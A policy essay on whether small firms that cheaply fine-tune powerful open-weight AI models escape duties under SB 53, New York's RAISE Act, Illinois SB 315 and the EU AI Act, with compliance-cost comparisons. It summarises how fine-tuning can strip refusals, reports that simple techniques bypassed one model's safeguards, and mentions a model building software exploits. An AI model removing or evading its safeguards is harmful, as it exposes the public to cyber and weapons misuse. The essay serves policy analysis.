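# Firm-size exemptions and capability thresholds for small teams that fine-tune powerful open AI models

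## How a small team comes to hold a powerful model

AI safety laws, and many proposals for new ones, exempt small companies from some or all of the duties that apply to the biggest developers, usually defining "small" by revenue or spending. These firm-size exemptions rest on the assumption that companies with powerful models are large. That assumption is sound for organisations that build a leading model from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but much weaker for those that modify a finished model.

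Suppose a firm with ten employees and $3 million in annual revenue downloads a model nearly as capable as the best in the world, spends about $1,000 on rented computing to retrain it for its customers, and sells access to the result. Those customers might be insurers who want claims sorted, or security consultants who test their clients' networks for weaknesses. The firm's accounts would look the same in both cases. This firm, called a modifier, is a small business by any ordinary measure, but its product has most of the abilities of a model that another company, the original developer, spent a very large sum to create.

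### What the firm downloads and what it changes

A modern AI model is a very large network of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number, called a weight, and training adjusts these numbers to improve the network's outputs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers do this in stages. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material through the network, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not yet adapted to a particular use. In post-training, developers adapt the model by training it on chosen examples of good answers and by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass an automated check.

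A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3 in July 2026 and with its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Moonshot posted the K3.1 Pro weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

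*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) calls a model open source only if its training data and code are released along with its weights. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the full data recipe. The ten-person firm therefore has the weights without a full record of what went into them. If a regulator asked how the original developer had trained the model, the firm could only pass on what that developer had published.

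Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which requires a large and costly cluster of chips if the model has trillions of weights. A cheaper method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added parameters. In the best-known version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the weights of one layer form a grid W with d rows and k columns. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two thin grids: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where r is a small number such as 16. The layer then uses W + BA instead of W. If d and k are both 10,000, the layer has 100 million original weights, but LoRA trains only 16 × (10,000 + 10,000) = 320,000 new numbers, about a third of one percent as many. Most of the saving is in memory, because the computer still runs the whole model on every training example but keeps the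 running records that training requires only for the added parameters.

Fine-tuning can take very different amounts of effort. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and the company used far more computing power for that second stage than it had the first time. The score on Moonshot's internal test of long coding projects rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. A team with $1,000 can't do that, but it can make a narrower change, such as teaching the model a house style, making it familiar with one kind of document, or changing its habits of answering or refusing.

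Running the model costs money too. Moonshot puts K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill about three terabytes of memory, so the firm would have to rent a group of linked chips for as long as it had customers. That expense is real, but it grows with sales. Smaller models also catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 result that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models from a year earlier or less.

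A small team can also gain capability through distillation, which means training a weaker "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. They also cite a reported cost of about $10,000, excluding pretraining, for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, on the outputs of the related model R1. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it does not by itself advance the frontier. But it can transfer skills from a closed model, whose weights outsiders cannot download, to an open one.

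### Capabilities and safeguards

A model's capabilities are what it can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, such as writing working software, finding a flaw in a program, or explaining a laboratory method. Its safeguards are the measures that stop it from doing some of those things on request. A developer can train the model to refuse, and the effects of that training are stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them too. A developer can also add filters, which are separate software that inspects requests and answers. Filters run on the server of whoever operates the model, so a firm that downloads the weights has no filters until it installs some, and the original developer cannot make it do so.

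An open-weight model can be nearly as capable as the leading closed models but have much weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks when the non-profit SaferAI tested it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against protected versions of Claude. Fasano and colleagues published this through Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so the comparison calls for some caution, though SaferAI's result on the earlier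 model makes it easier to believe.

Moonshot says it reduced the hacking material in K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the model's weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This limits the capability itself, so a modifier who wanted the missing skill would have to teach it to the model, which is a different task from undoing a refusal.

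Much of the argument about small modifiers depends on whether they added a dangerous ability or removed a safeguard. Suppose the ten-person firm's training has removed the model's refusals and taught it nothing new. The original developer created and paid for the dangerous ability, and the firm removed the protection. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about the law. Those who think the firm should answer for everything its product can do will want to regulate it like a large laboratory. Those who think it should answer only for what it changed will want a narrower duty, perhaps to restore the refusals or add filters. If the downloaded model had hardly any safeguards, as with GLM-5.2, the firm has removed almost nothing, and the narrower duty would require almost nothing of it. If the firm has trained in a skill that the original developer held back, the added capability is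 the firm's own work, and its small size is a poor reason to exempt it.

### How close open models are to the frontier

This matters mainly because the models available for download are now powerful. They were well behind the best closed models in 2023 and are now a few months behind, though the exact gap depends on what one measures.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on December 3, gives the most recent general estimate. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that places models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights were published. By December 3, no better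 open model had appeared, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, then stood at 368. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

A lag counted in this way grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops. The lag at release has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. K3.1 Pro, however, ranked higher against the frontier at its launch in October than any open-weight model before it. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted its Artificial Analysis score of 55, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and 53 for three other top closed models.

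Other general measures give similar estimates. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by four months on average since January, a difference about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated the lag at roughly 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis of October 16, 2026, that GLM-5.3 scored about as well on Epoch's cyber index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that, for most subjects, the group estimates each benchmark's difficulty from its general index and then rates models only on that subject's benchmarks. For cyber, it also adds security benchmarks that the general index lacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a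 government body that tests models, reached a similar result with its own evaluations in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, that lag had been six to ten months.

Both cyber estimates predate the K3.1 Pro weights. Moonshot says it cut hacking data from that model's training, so the model's high general score is no reason to assume that the cyber gap has closed to three months.

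All these numbers may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from spring 2026, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones, probably because developers can train towards questions they have seen. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they never released, in which case open models are further behind the true frontier than the public one.

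For a law about dangerous models, though, what a model can do matters more than how far it trails the best one. A model that can build a working attack can do so whether or not a better model exists. In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help. By August, GLM-5.3 was free to download, and Fasano and colleagues judged it strong at the same kind of work. Epoch AI later reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that were published but not yet shipped to users. Each attack cost about $1,000, the same as the ten-person firm spends on fine-tuning. Defenders can also use these abilities to find and fix the flaws first. On the estimates above, an ability that first appears in a closed commercial model becomes available to a ten-person firm some two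 to ten months later.

### Three ways to draw the line

A size threshold is a legal line based on a firm's revenue, spending or headcount. It is easy to apply because both the company and its regulator can check the company's accounts. At $3 million in revenue, the ten-person firm would fall below any line meant to single out large companies. This would be true whether it used K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 or a much weaker model, because the threshold doesn't measure what the model can do.

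A compute threshold classifies models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More training computation has tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. When a firm modifies an existing model, it is difficult to decide whose computation counts. The original developer's total is far larger than the firm's addition, so the same model can fall above or below the threshold depending on whether the law adds the two together.

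A capability threshold is based on what a model can do in tests, such as how much it helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. This kind of threshold measures the danger most directly, but it is the hardest to administer because somebody has to design the tests, pay for them and decide which score is too high. Testers also have to choose whether to measure the model with its safeguards working or removed, and for an open-weight model that choice can determine the result.

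Lawmakers can combine firm-size and capability thresholds. Under a two-part test, a rule applies only if both the firm and the model are above their thresholds, so a ten-person firm below the size threshold is exempt however capable its model is. A rule based on capability alone would cover the firm and might require work that ten people cannot do. The dispute is over whether small firms should still get relief when the model they have fine-tuned is powerful.

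## What today's laws and proposals ask of a small modifier

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from the most powerful AI models, and the European Union has a broader AI law with rules for such models. All four laws use a compute threshold to identify these models. The ten-person firm is hard to classify under any of them, because it sells a powerful model but did almost none of the training. None of the four clearly requires the firm to test whether its modified model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, or to restore refusals that its fine-tuning removed.

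### California's SB 53

Of the three state laws, only California's is already in force. *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Counting affiliates' revenue keeps a large company from avoiding the large-developer category by using a small subsidiary, but it doesn't affect an independent firm with $3 million in revenue.

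Large frontier developers have the heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk and what they do about it. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

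Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly here as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control. If a customer of the ten-person firm used the firm's model to attack a hospital network but personally directed each step, the attack might fall outside the definition.

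A frontier developer below the revenue line has much lighter duties. When it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a notice with its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. An ordinary model card, the short description that usually accompanies a release, is enough. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and it must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A team of ten could write the notice in an afternoon, and none of these duties would require it to test the model or install a filter.

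Enforcement is lighter still, because California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation only from a large frontier developer. A smaller frontier developer that never published its notice would break the law without facing that penalty. The whistleblower rules are stronger because they let employees sue any frontier developer that retaliates against them, and a court can award attorney's fees. But they protect only staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, and a ten-person firm may have nobody in that role.

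### Whose computing power counts

If the firm fine-tunes a model whose original developer used more than 10^26 operations, the modified model is also a frontier model, because SB 53 counts the computation for both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. It is much less clear that the firm is a frontier developer and owes even the lighter duties.

The definition of a frontier developer covers a person who trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A literal reading excludes the firm. If the threshold of 10^26 operations costs $100 million to reach, the firm's $1,000 buys 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. But the definition also refers to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, which include the original training run. On this broader reading, the computing power used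 in the original run counts toward the firm's total once the firm adds its $1,000 of training.

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, called the obligations of companies that fine-tune open-weight models unclear, and thought the statute seemed to favour the cumulative count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative, but that description concerns the model. Both readings place the modified model above the threshold, but they differ on whether the law covers the person who modified it.

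The narrower reading has more support in the text. If anyone who further trained a frontier model counted as its developer, the words about how much computing power "the person" used would add nothing, and courts usually try to read a law so that every phrase has an effect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), also described a frontier developer as someone with access to the necessary level of computing power. In its findings, the Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier" and warned that such companies' models may need further legislation later.

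Those findings fit the ten-person firm imperfectly, because its product may be close to the frontier even though the firm is small. The text of SB 53 also supports the broader reading, since it counts modifications that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model" and does not require that model to be the developer's own. Still, the statute does not settle which reading is correct.

The ten-person firm would have no duties under the narrower reading and a short list of duties, with no civil penalty from the state, under the broader one. The choice of reading matters much more for a large company outside the AI industry. Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively. If Qwen's training passed 10^26 operations and Airbnb fine-tuned it for customer service, the broader reading could make Airbnb a frontier developer, and its revenue would then put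 it in the tier with heavier duties. The narrower reading would leave out companies such as Harvey and Character.AI, which could build products near the frontier on open-weight models with little oversight.

Modifiers and regulators may both be unable to calculate a model's total training computation. Alibaba did not disclose how much computation it used for Qwen, so a firm that builds on it might not know whether it is above the threshold. Distillation makes the calculation harder, because a student model takes far less computation to train than its teacher did. Curl suggests that officials may need to count the teacher's computation as well, but SB 53 has no clause that does so.

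As a compromise, Curl proposes counting all the computation behind a model but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exclude Airbnb. It is less clear whether it would exclude a firm whose only business is a modified model and whose total revenue is $3 million.

California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on these definitions by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether people can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can check the answer, and the cumulative count is weak on both points. SB 53 only lets the department advise the Legislature, which would have to pass any change, although Curl wrote that the department can update the definition.

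The original developer's duties after someone else modifies its model are also uncertain. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* objects that the original developer might have to publish a new report when an unaffiliated party substantially alters its model, perhaps without its knowledge. That reading seems strained, because the duty applies before or when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, and the original developer has not deployed it. Incident reports are a harder case, because a frontier developer must report incidents involving "its" frontier models, and SB 53 does not define when a modified copy stops being one of them.

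### From $100 million to $500 million

Until July 2025, SB 53 had no revenue threshold and defined a large developer only by training computation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53* analysis (2025), dated July 16, proposed adding a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening startups. The committee took the figure from a transparency framework that Anthropic had published nine days before. It also cited experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom, whose report concluded that training computation might work best as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look.

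By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's analysis that month lists the increase among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The same amendments dropped independent audits planned for 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis does not connect the $500 million figure to any estimate of the risk from companies with revenues between the old and new thresholds.

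The amendments reduced the duties of companies earning between $100 million and $500 million and slightly increased them for companies earning less. The July proposal applied only to large developers, which excluded any company below $100 million. The September version created the lower tier, so a company that trains a frontier model and earns $50 million now has to publish the short notice and report incidents.

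Lawmakers also removed a provision meant to address the gap the ten-person firm may fall into. The July text required the Attorney General to send the Legislature a proposal if developers that had fewer resources or were well behind the frontier came to pose substantial catastrophic risk. The final law replaced this requirement with a finding that more legislation may be needed.

### How SB 1047 divided responsibility

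SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with fine-tuning directly. It would have required developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, to adopt safety protocols and take reasonable care against critical harms. Its drafters tried several ways of deciding when a modified model became someone else's responsibility.

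Under one draft of SB 1047, a modified model stopped counting as a derivative of the original if the modifier used more than 25% of the original training computation, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. Below that share, the original developer had done most of the work and stayed responsible. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis instead describes a fixed threshold, under which a fine-tuned version of a covered model was itself a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30% of the original training computation for a model right at the 10^26-operation threshold.

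A version of SB 1047 summarised in Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* set its threshold by spending. Whoever spent $10 million or more on fine-tuning a covered model was responsible for the result, and the original developer was responsible for anything cheaper. The ten-person firm's $1,000 job is one ten-thousandth of that threshold, so the firm would have had no duties as a developer. The original developer would have been responsible for the modified model, even if it had published the weights and had no connection to the firm.

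In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 focused only on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold and added a revenue threshold for its main duties. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's rule on cheap fine-tunes.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also started with a different size test. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the original act combined the 10^26 threshold with a training cost above $100 million and also covered distilled models. After Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's and left out distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports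 that the amendment added the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The New York State Senate's amended text, *S. 8828*, repeats California's definitions of frontier model and frontier developer almost word for word, so it leaves the same uncertainty about modifiers. If the ten-person firm is a frontier developer, it must publish the same short notice and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. As in California, the civil penalties cover only large frontier developers. The act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities engaged in academic research. It has no general exemption for small businesses, and its definition of a person includes a group of people acting in concert,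 so an informal team without a company could count.

New York has said slightly more about models that outsiders modify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces Hochul's approval memo, which lets a developer state in an incident report the limits of what it knows when an unaffiliated third party has modified the model. This implies that the original developer may still have to report an incident after an outsider fine-tunes its model. The reporting section of the amended act does not include the memo's sentence, but another section lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

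Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, signed on July 6 and effective from January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the yearly audits in 2028 and requires them only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Below that threshold, a frontier developer must publish the notice, report incidents within 72 hours and respect whistleblower protections. The civil penalties for breaking these rules again apply only to large developers.

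Illinois defines a frontier developer differently, as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one. Omitting the phrase about what "the person has used" removes some support for the narrower reading, but not all of it, because "using computing power" would be redundant if any further training of a frontier model made someone a frontier developer. Courts in Illinois and California could reach different answers about the same ten people and the same model.

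New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and share the cost of administering the law. The penalty for not filing, which is $1,000 a day in Illinois, should not apply to a small modifier, because it punishes failure to make a required filing and only large developers are required to file. The wording could still worry a small modifier, since the clause covers "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without filing, and neither state defines "large frontier model."

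### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Regulators can also put a model below the threshold in this category because of its capabilities. According to the California committee's comparison of the Act with SB 53, they can consider a model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert them to such models.

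Article 53 exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic technical information, from preparing the usual technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so the original developer of an open-weight model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the full set of duties.

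The ten-person firm does not normally take on those duties. The European Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Even above that level, the act's recitals would limit an ordinary modifier's obligations to its own changes. It could, for instance, add information about new training data to the existing documentation.

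The firm can still have duties because of what it sells. The AI Act distinguishes models from AI systems, the products built on them, and regulates some systems by their use. A hiring tool can be high-risk whether it runs on K3.1 Pro or a much weaker model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those inside regulated products.

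At this stage, a firm's size changes how heavy its duties are. Small and medium-sized enterprises, which under EU definitions have fewer than 250 staff and meet a limit on turnover or assets, can submit simplified technical documents and scale their quality management to their size. Their maximum fine is the lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum, while larger companies face the higher. If the limits are 3% and €15 million, a firm with $3 million in revenue risks at most about $90,000. The Omnibus extended this relief to small mid-caps, companies somewhat too large to qualify as small or medium-sized. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act, shows small mid-caps added to the opening article's list of businesses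 the law aims to support. The rules for general-purpose models stayed in place, according to DLA Piper (2026).

The Omnibus also added a rule that comes close to a safeguards duty for modifiers. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Cuatrecasas explains that a provider breaks the ban if it intends that result, or if the system's design or training makes the result reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken adequate safety measures. A small firm that stripped the safeguards from an image model and sold access could fall under this rule regardless of its revenue or how much computation it used. There is no equivalent rule for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

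Supervision is also split between the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office has exclusive authority over a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. If a firm builds on somebody else's weights, national authorities would ordinarily supervise the product, while the AI Office deals with the original developer about the model.

### Federal proposals in the United States

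Federal action imposes fewer binding duties on private companies. A June 2026 executive order on AI directs federal agencies, and such orders generally can't create duties for private firms without a statute behind them. The voluntary framework that followed in August reportedly covers only closed models. If so, it excludes K3.1 Pro and every product built on its weights, however capable, and the ten-person firm would have nothing to sign.

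The draft Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and a Senate draft could each change this if Congress enacts it. A compute threshold in any of them would raise the question of whose training counts, which California left open. A size threshold could exempt a small modifier altogether, as SB 53's July 2025 draft did, or leave it with lighter duties, as the final law may.

A federal law could also remove the states' current requirements. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a state-approved federal standard that is at least equivalent. Illinois allows this for its whole act but requires the federal standard to include independent audits. If Congress overrode the state laws and exempted small companies, the firm would no longer have to provide even the disputed notice and incident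 reports.

### Anthropic's proposal and the two-part test

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that federal rules cover a developer only if its model took more than 10^25 operations to train and the company had either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The compute threshold is one-tenth of California's, so it would cover more models. The spending condition would include a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold much, which SB 53 leaves in its lower tier. Because the revenue condition is limited to AI revenue, a travel company's bookings would not count, although its research budget might still bring it under the rules.

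The ten-person firm meets neither financial condition, so the compute threshold doesn't matter for it. The table compares a two-part test like this with a rule under which either condition is enough.

| Case | Both conditions required | Either condition enough |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm, capable model | Covered | Covered |
| Large firm, weak model | Not covered | Covered |
| Small firm, capable model | Not covered | Covered |
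| Small firm, weak model | Not covered | Not covered |

Under a two-part test, only changing the size condition can bring in a small firm. Lowering the compute threshold or improving the capability test cannot. An "either" rule covers the small firm with a capable model, but it also covers a supermarket chain with a simple customer-service chatbot, which few people concerned about catastrophic risk want to regulate in this way. Lawmakers who want to cover the ten-person firm can instead drop the size condition and judge the model alone, which covers the first and third cases and leaves out the supermarket.

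SB 53 uses a two-part test for its heavier duties and a threshold based on computation alone for its lighter ones. Both tiers use computation as a proxy for capability, so a "capable model" in the table means, in practice, one trained with enough computation. No state bases its duties on a model's score on a dangerous-capability test.

The next table shows the positions of the original developer and the firm under each regime. It assumes that the original developer is above every financial threshold and released an open-weight model above every compute threshold.

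| Regime | Trigger | Duty on the original developer | Duty on the ten-person firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | Unsettled: either none, or a short notice, incident reports and whistleblower rules |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Similar, with reports within 72 hours and a disclosure filing | Unsettled: either none, or a short notice and incident reports |
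| Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | Same thresholds, different definition of a developer | Similar to New York, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Unsettled: either none, or a short notice, incident reports and whistleblower rules |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation on other criteria | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | None for the model; rules for the product depend on its use, with relief for small firms |
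| US voluntary framework, August 2026 | Reportedly closed models only | None | None |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 operations and $100 million training cost | Reasonable care, including for fine-tunes under $10 million | None as a developer |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | 10^25 operations, and $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending | Covered | None |

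## The case for exempting small firms

People who want to exempt firms like the ten-person modifier give two main reasons. One is that safety rules take up a far larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's. The other is that the gravest risks come from how a few very large companies operate, so regulators should concentrate on those companies. Someone can accept either reason without the other. People concerned about cost usually favor a threshold based on revenue, while those concerned about how large developers operate favor one based on research spending.

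### Why compliance weighs more on small firms

Much of the cost of following a rule is fixed, meaning it hardly grows with the size of the company. Somebody has to read the law, work out whether it applies, write the required documents and keep them up to date. A company with $1 billion in sales may need longer documents than one with $3 million, but not 300 times as long, and it can spread the expense over many more customers. If the difference is large enough, small competitors give up or never start, so a rule meant to restrain the biggest companies protects them from competition.

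Appenzeller and Perault (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. Both work at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. They would rather have lawmakers regulate how people use AI than how companies develop it. If a law must have a threshold, they want it to depend on revenue, because a company with large sales can pay for lawyers and auditors. They object that thresholds based on training cost or computation cover startups that spend heavily before selling anything.

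They also think revenue is easier to measure than development cost. Revenue belongs to one company and appears in its accounts. To show why cost is harder to measure, they use a small model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on reasoning examples from one of its own models. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000. Producing the examples very likely cost millions, and all the research that both companies put into the underlying models may have cost close to $1 billion. A cost threshold of $100 million could include or exclude this model, depending on which of these sums a regulator counted.

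In a16z's later conversation *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller describes a typical startup as seven people around a table, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. They spend much of their investors' money on computing. Writing an impact report would slow them down substantially, and some founders have put off expanding to Europe because of its rules.

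Andreessen Horowitz profits when its startups do, so it has an interest in light rules for them. Its partners also sit on these companies' boards and see difficulties that outsiders miss. But Appenzeller and Perault give no figures for what compliance costs, and some of the thresholds they suggest would exempt far more than startups. They mention a Texas proposal with a threshold of $100 billion in revenue, which would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic when the essay appeared, and they consider the $5 million threshold in a Colorado proposal much too low.

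### What compliance costs a small firm

Most of the detailed estimates of compliance costs concern the EU's AI Act and cover high-risk systems such as hiring tools rather than frontier models. They are also forecasts. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) acknowledges that no reliable calculations of these costs existed, because most of the Act did not yet apply.

The Brussels think tank CEPS helped write the cost study behind the original proposal. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) puts the cost of a new quality management system (the written procedures a company uses to keep its product within the rules) at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year for maintenance. A company pays the full amount only if it sells a high-risk system and doesn't already have a quality management system. CEPS published the paper to correct a claim by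 Mueller, of the Center for Data Innovation, that a typical small or mid-sized business with a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000.

The Commission's estimate is much lower, with a theoretical maximum of about €10,000 for a high-risk system whose provider already follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases.

The table applies these estimates to a firm with €3 million in revenue, about the size of the ten-person firm, and to one with €500 million. Both firms are assumed to pay the same amount, although the larger one would probably have more products to check.

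| Estimate | Cost | Share of €3 million | Share of €500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, firm with standard procedures | €10,000 | 0.3% | 0.002% |
| CEPS, new quality management system, low | €193,000 | 6.4% | 0.04% |
| CEPS, new quality management system, high | €330,000 | 11% | 0.07% |
| CEPS, yearly maintenance | €71,400 | 2.4% | 0.01% |

A cost of 11% of revenue could wipe out a small firm's profit for the year, while 0.3% would be a minor expense. Much of the difference depends on whether the firm already has written procedures, which a ten-person startup may well lack.

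An estimate for a somewhat larger company falls in between. Pellegrino's *The AI Act* reports that Intellera Consulting modeled a company with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue. It estimated that compliance would cost the company €301,200, or 1.3% of revenue, and €229,444 with help from European innovation hubs and testing facilities. Another method, which tied the cost to the market value of AI, gave about €4 million for the same company. The estimates differ more than tenfold depending on the method, so no single figure is strong evidence.

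*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites the most widely repeated figure, that compliance with the AI Act could reach 17% of an AI system's total cost. According to CEPS, this figure applies only to high-risk systems whose makers previously did none of what the Act requires. A percentage is also of little use for measuring small firms' disadvantage, because the amount it represents rises and falls with spending. For the ten-person firm's $1,000 fine-tuning job, 17% would be $170. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* makes a similar point about economy-wide totals, which can't show whether small businesses bear more than their share.

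An American estimate is higher but has a weaker basis. AEI (2025), a Washington think tank, used four language models to estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade. The yearly cost would be 7% to 20% of the ten-person firm's revenue. However, the bill has little to do with catastrophic risk.

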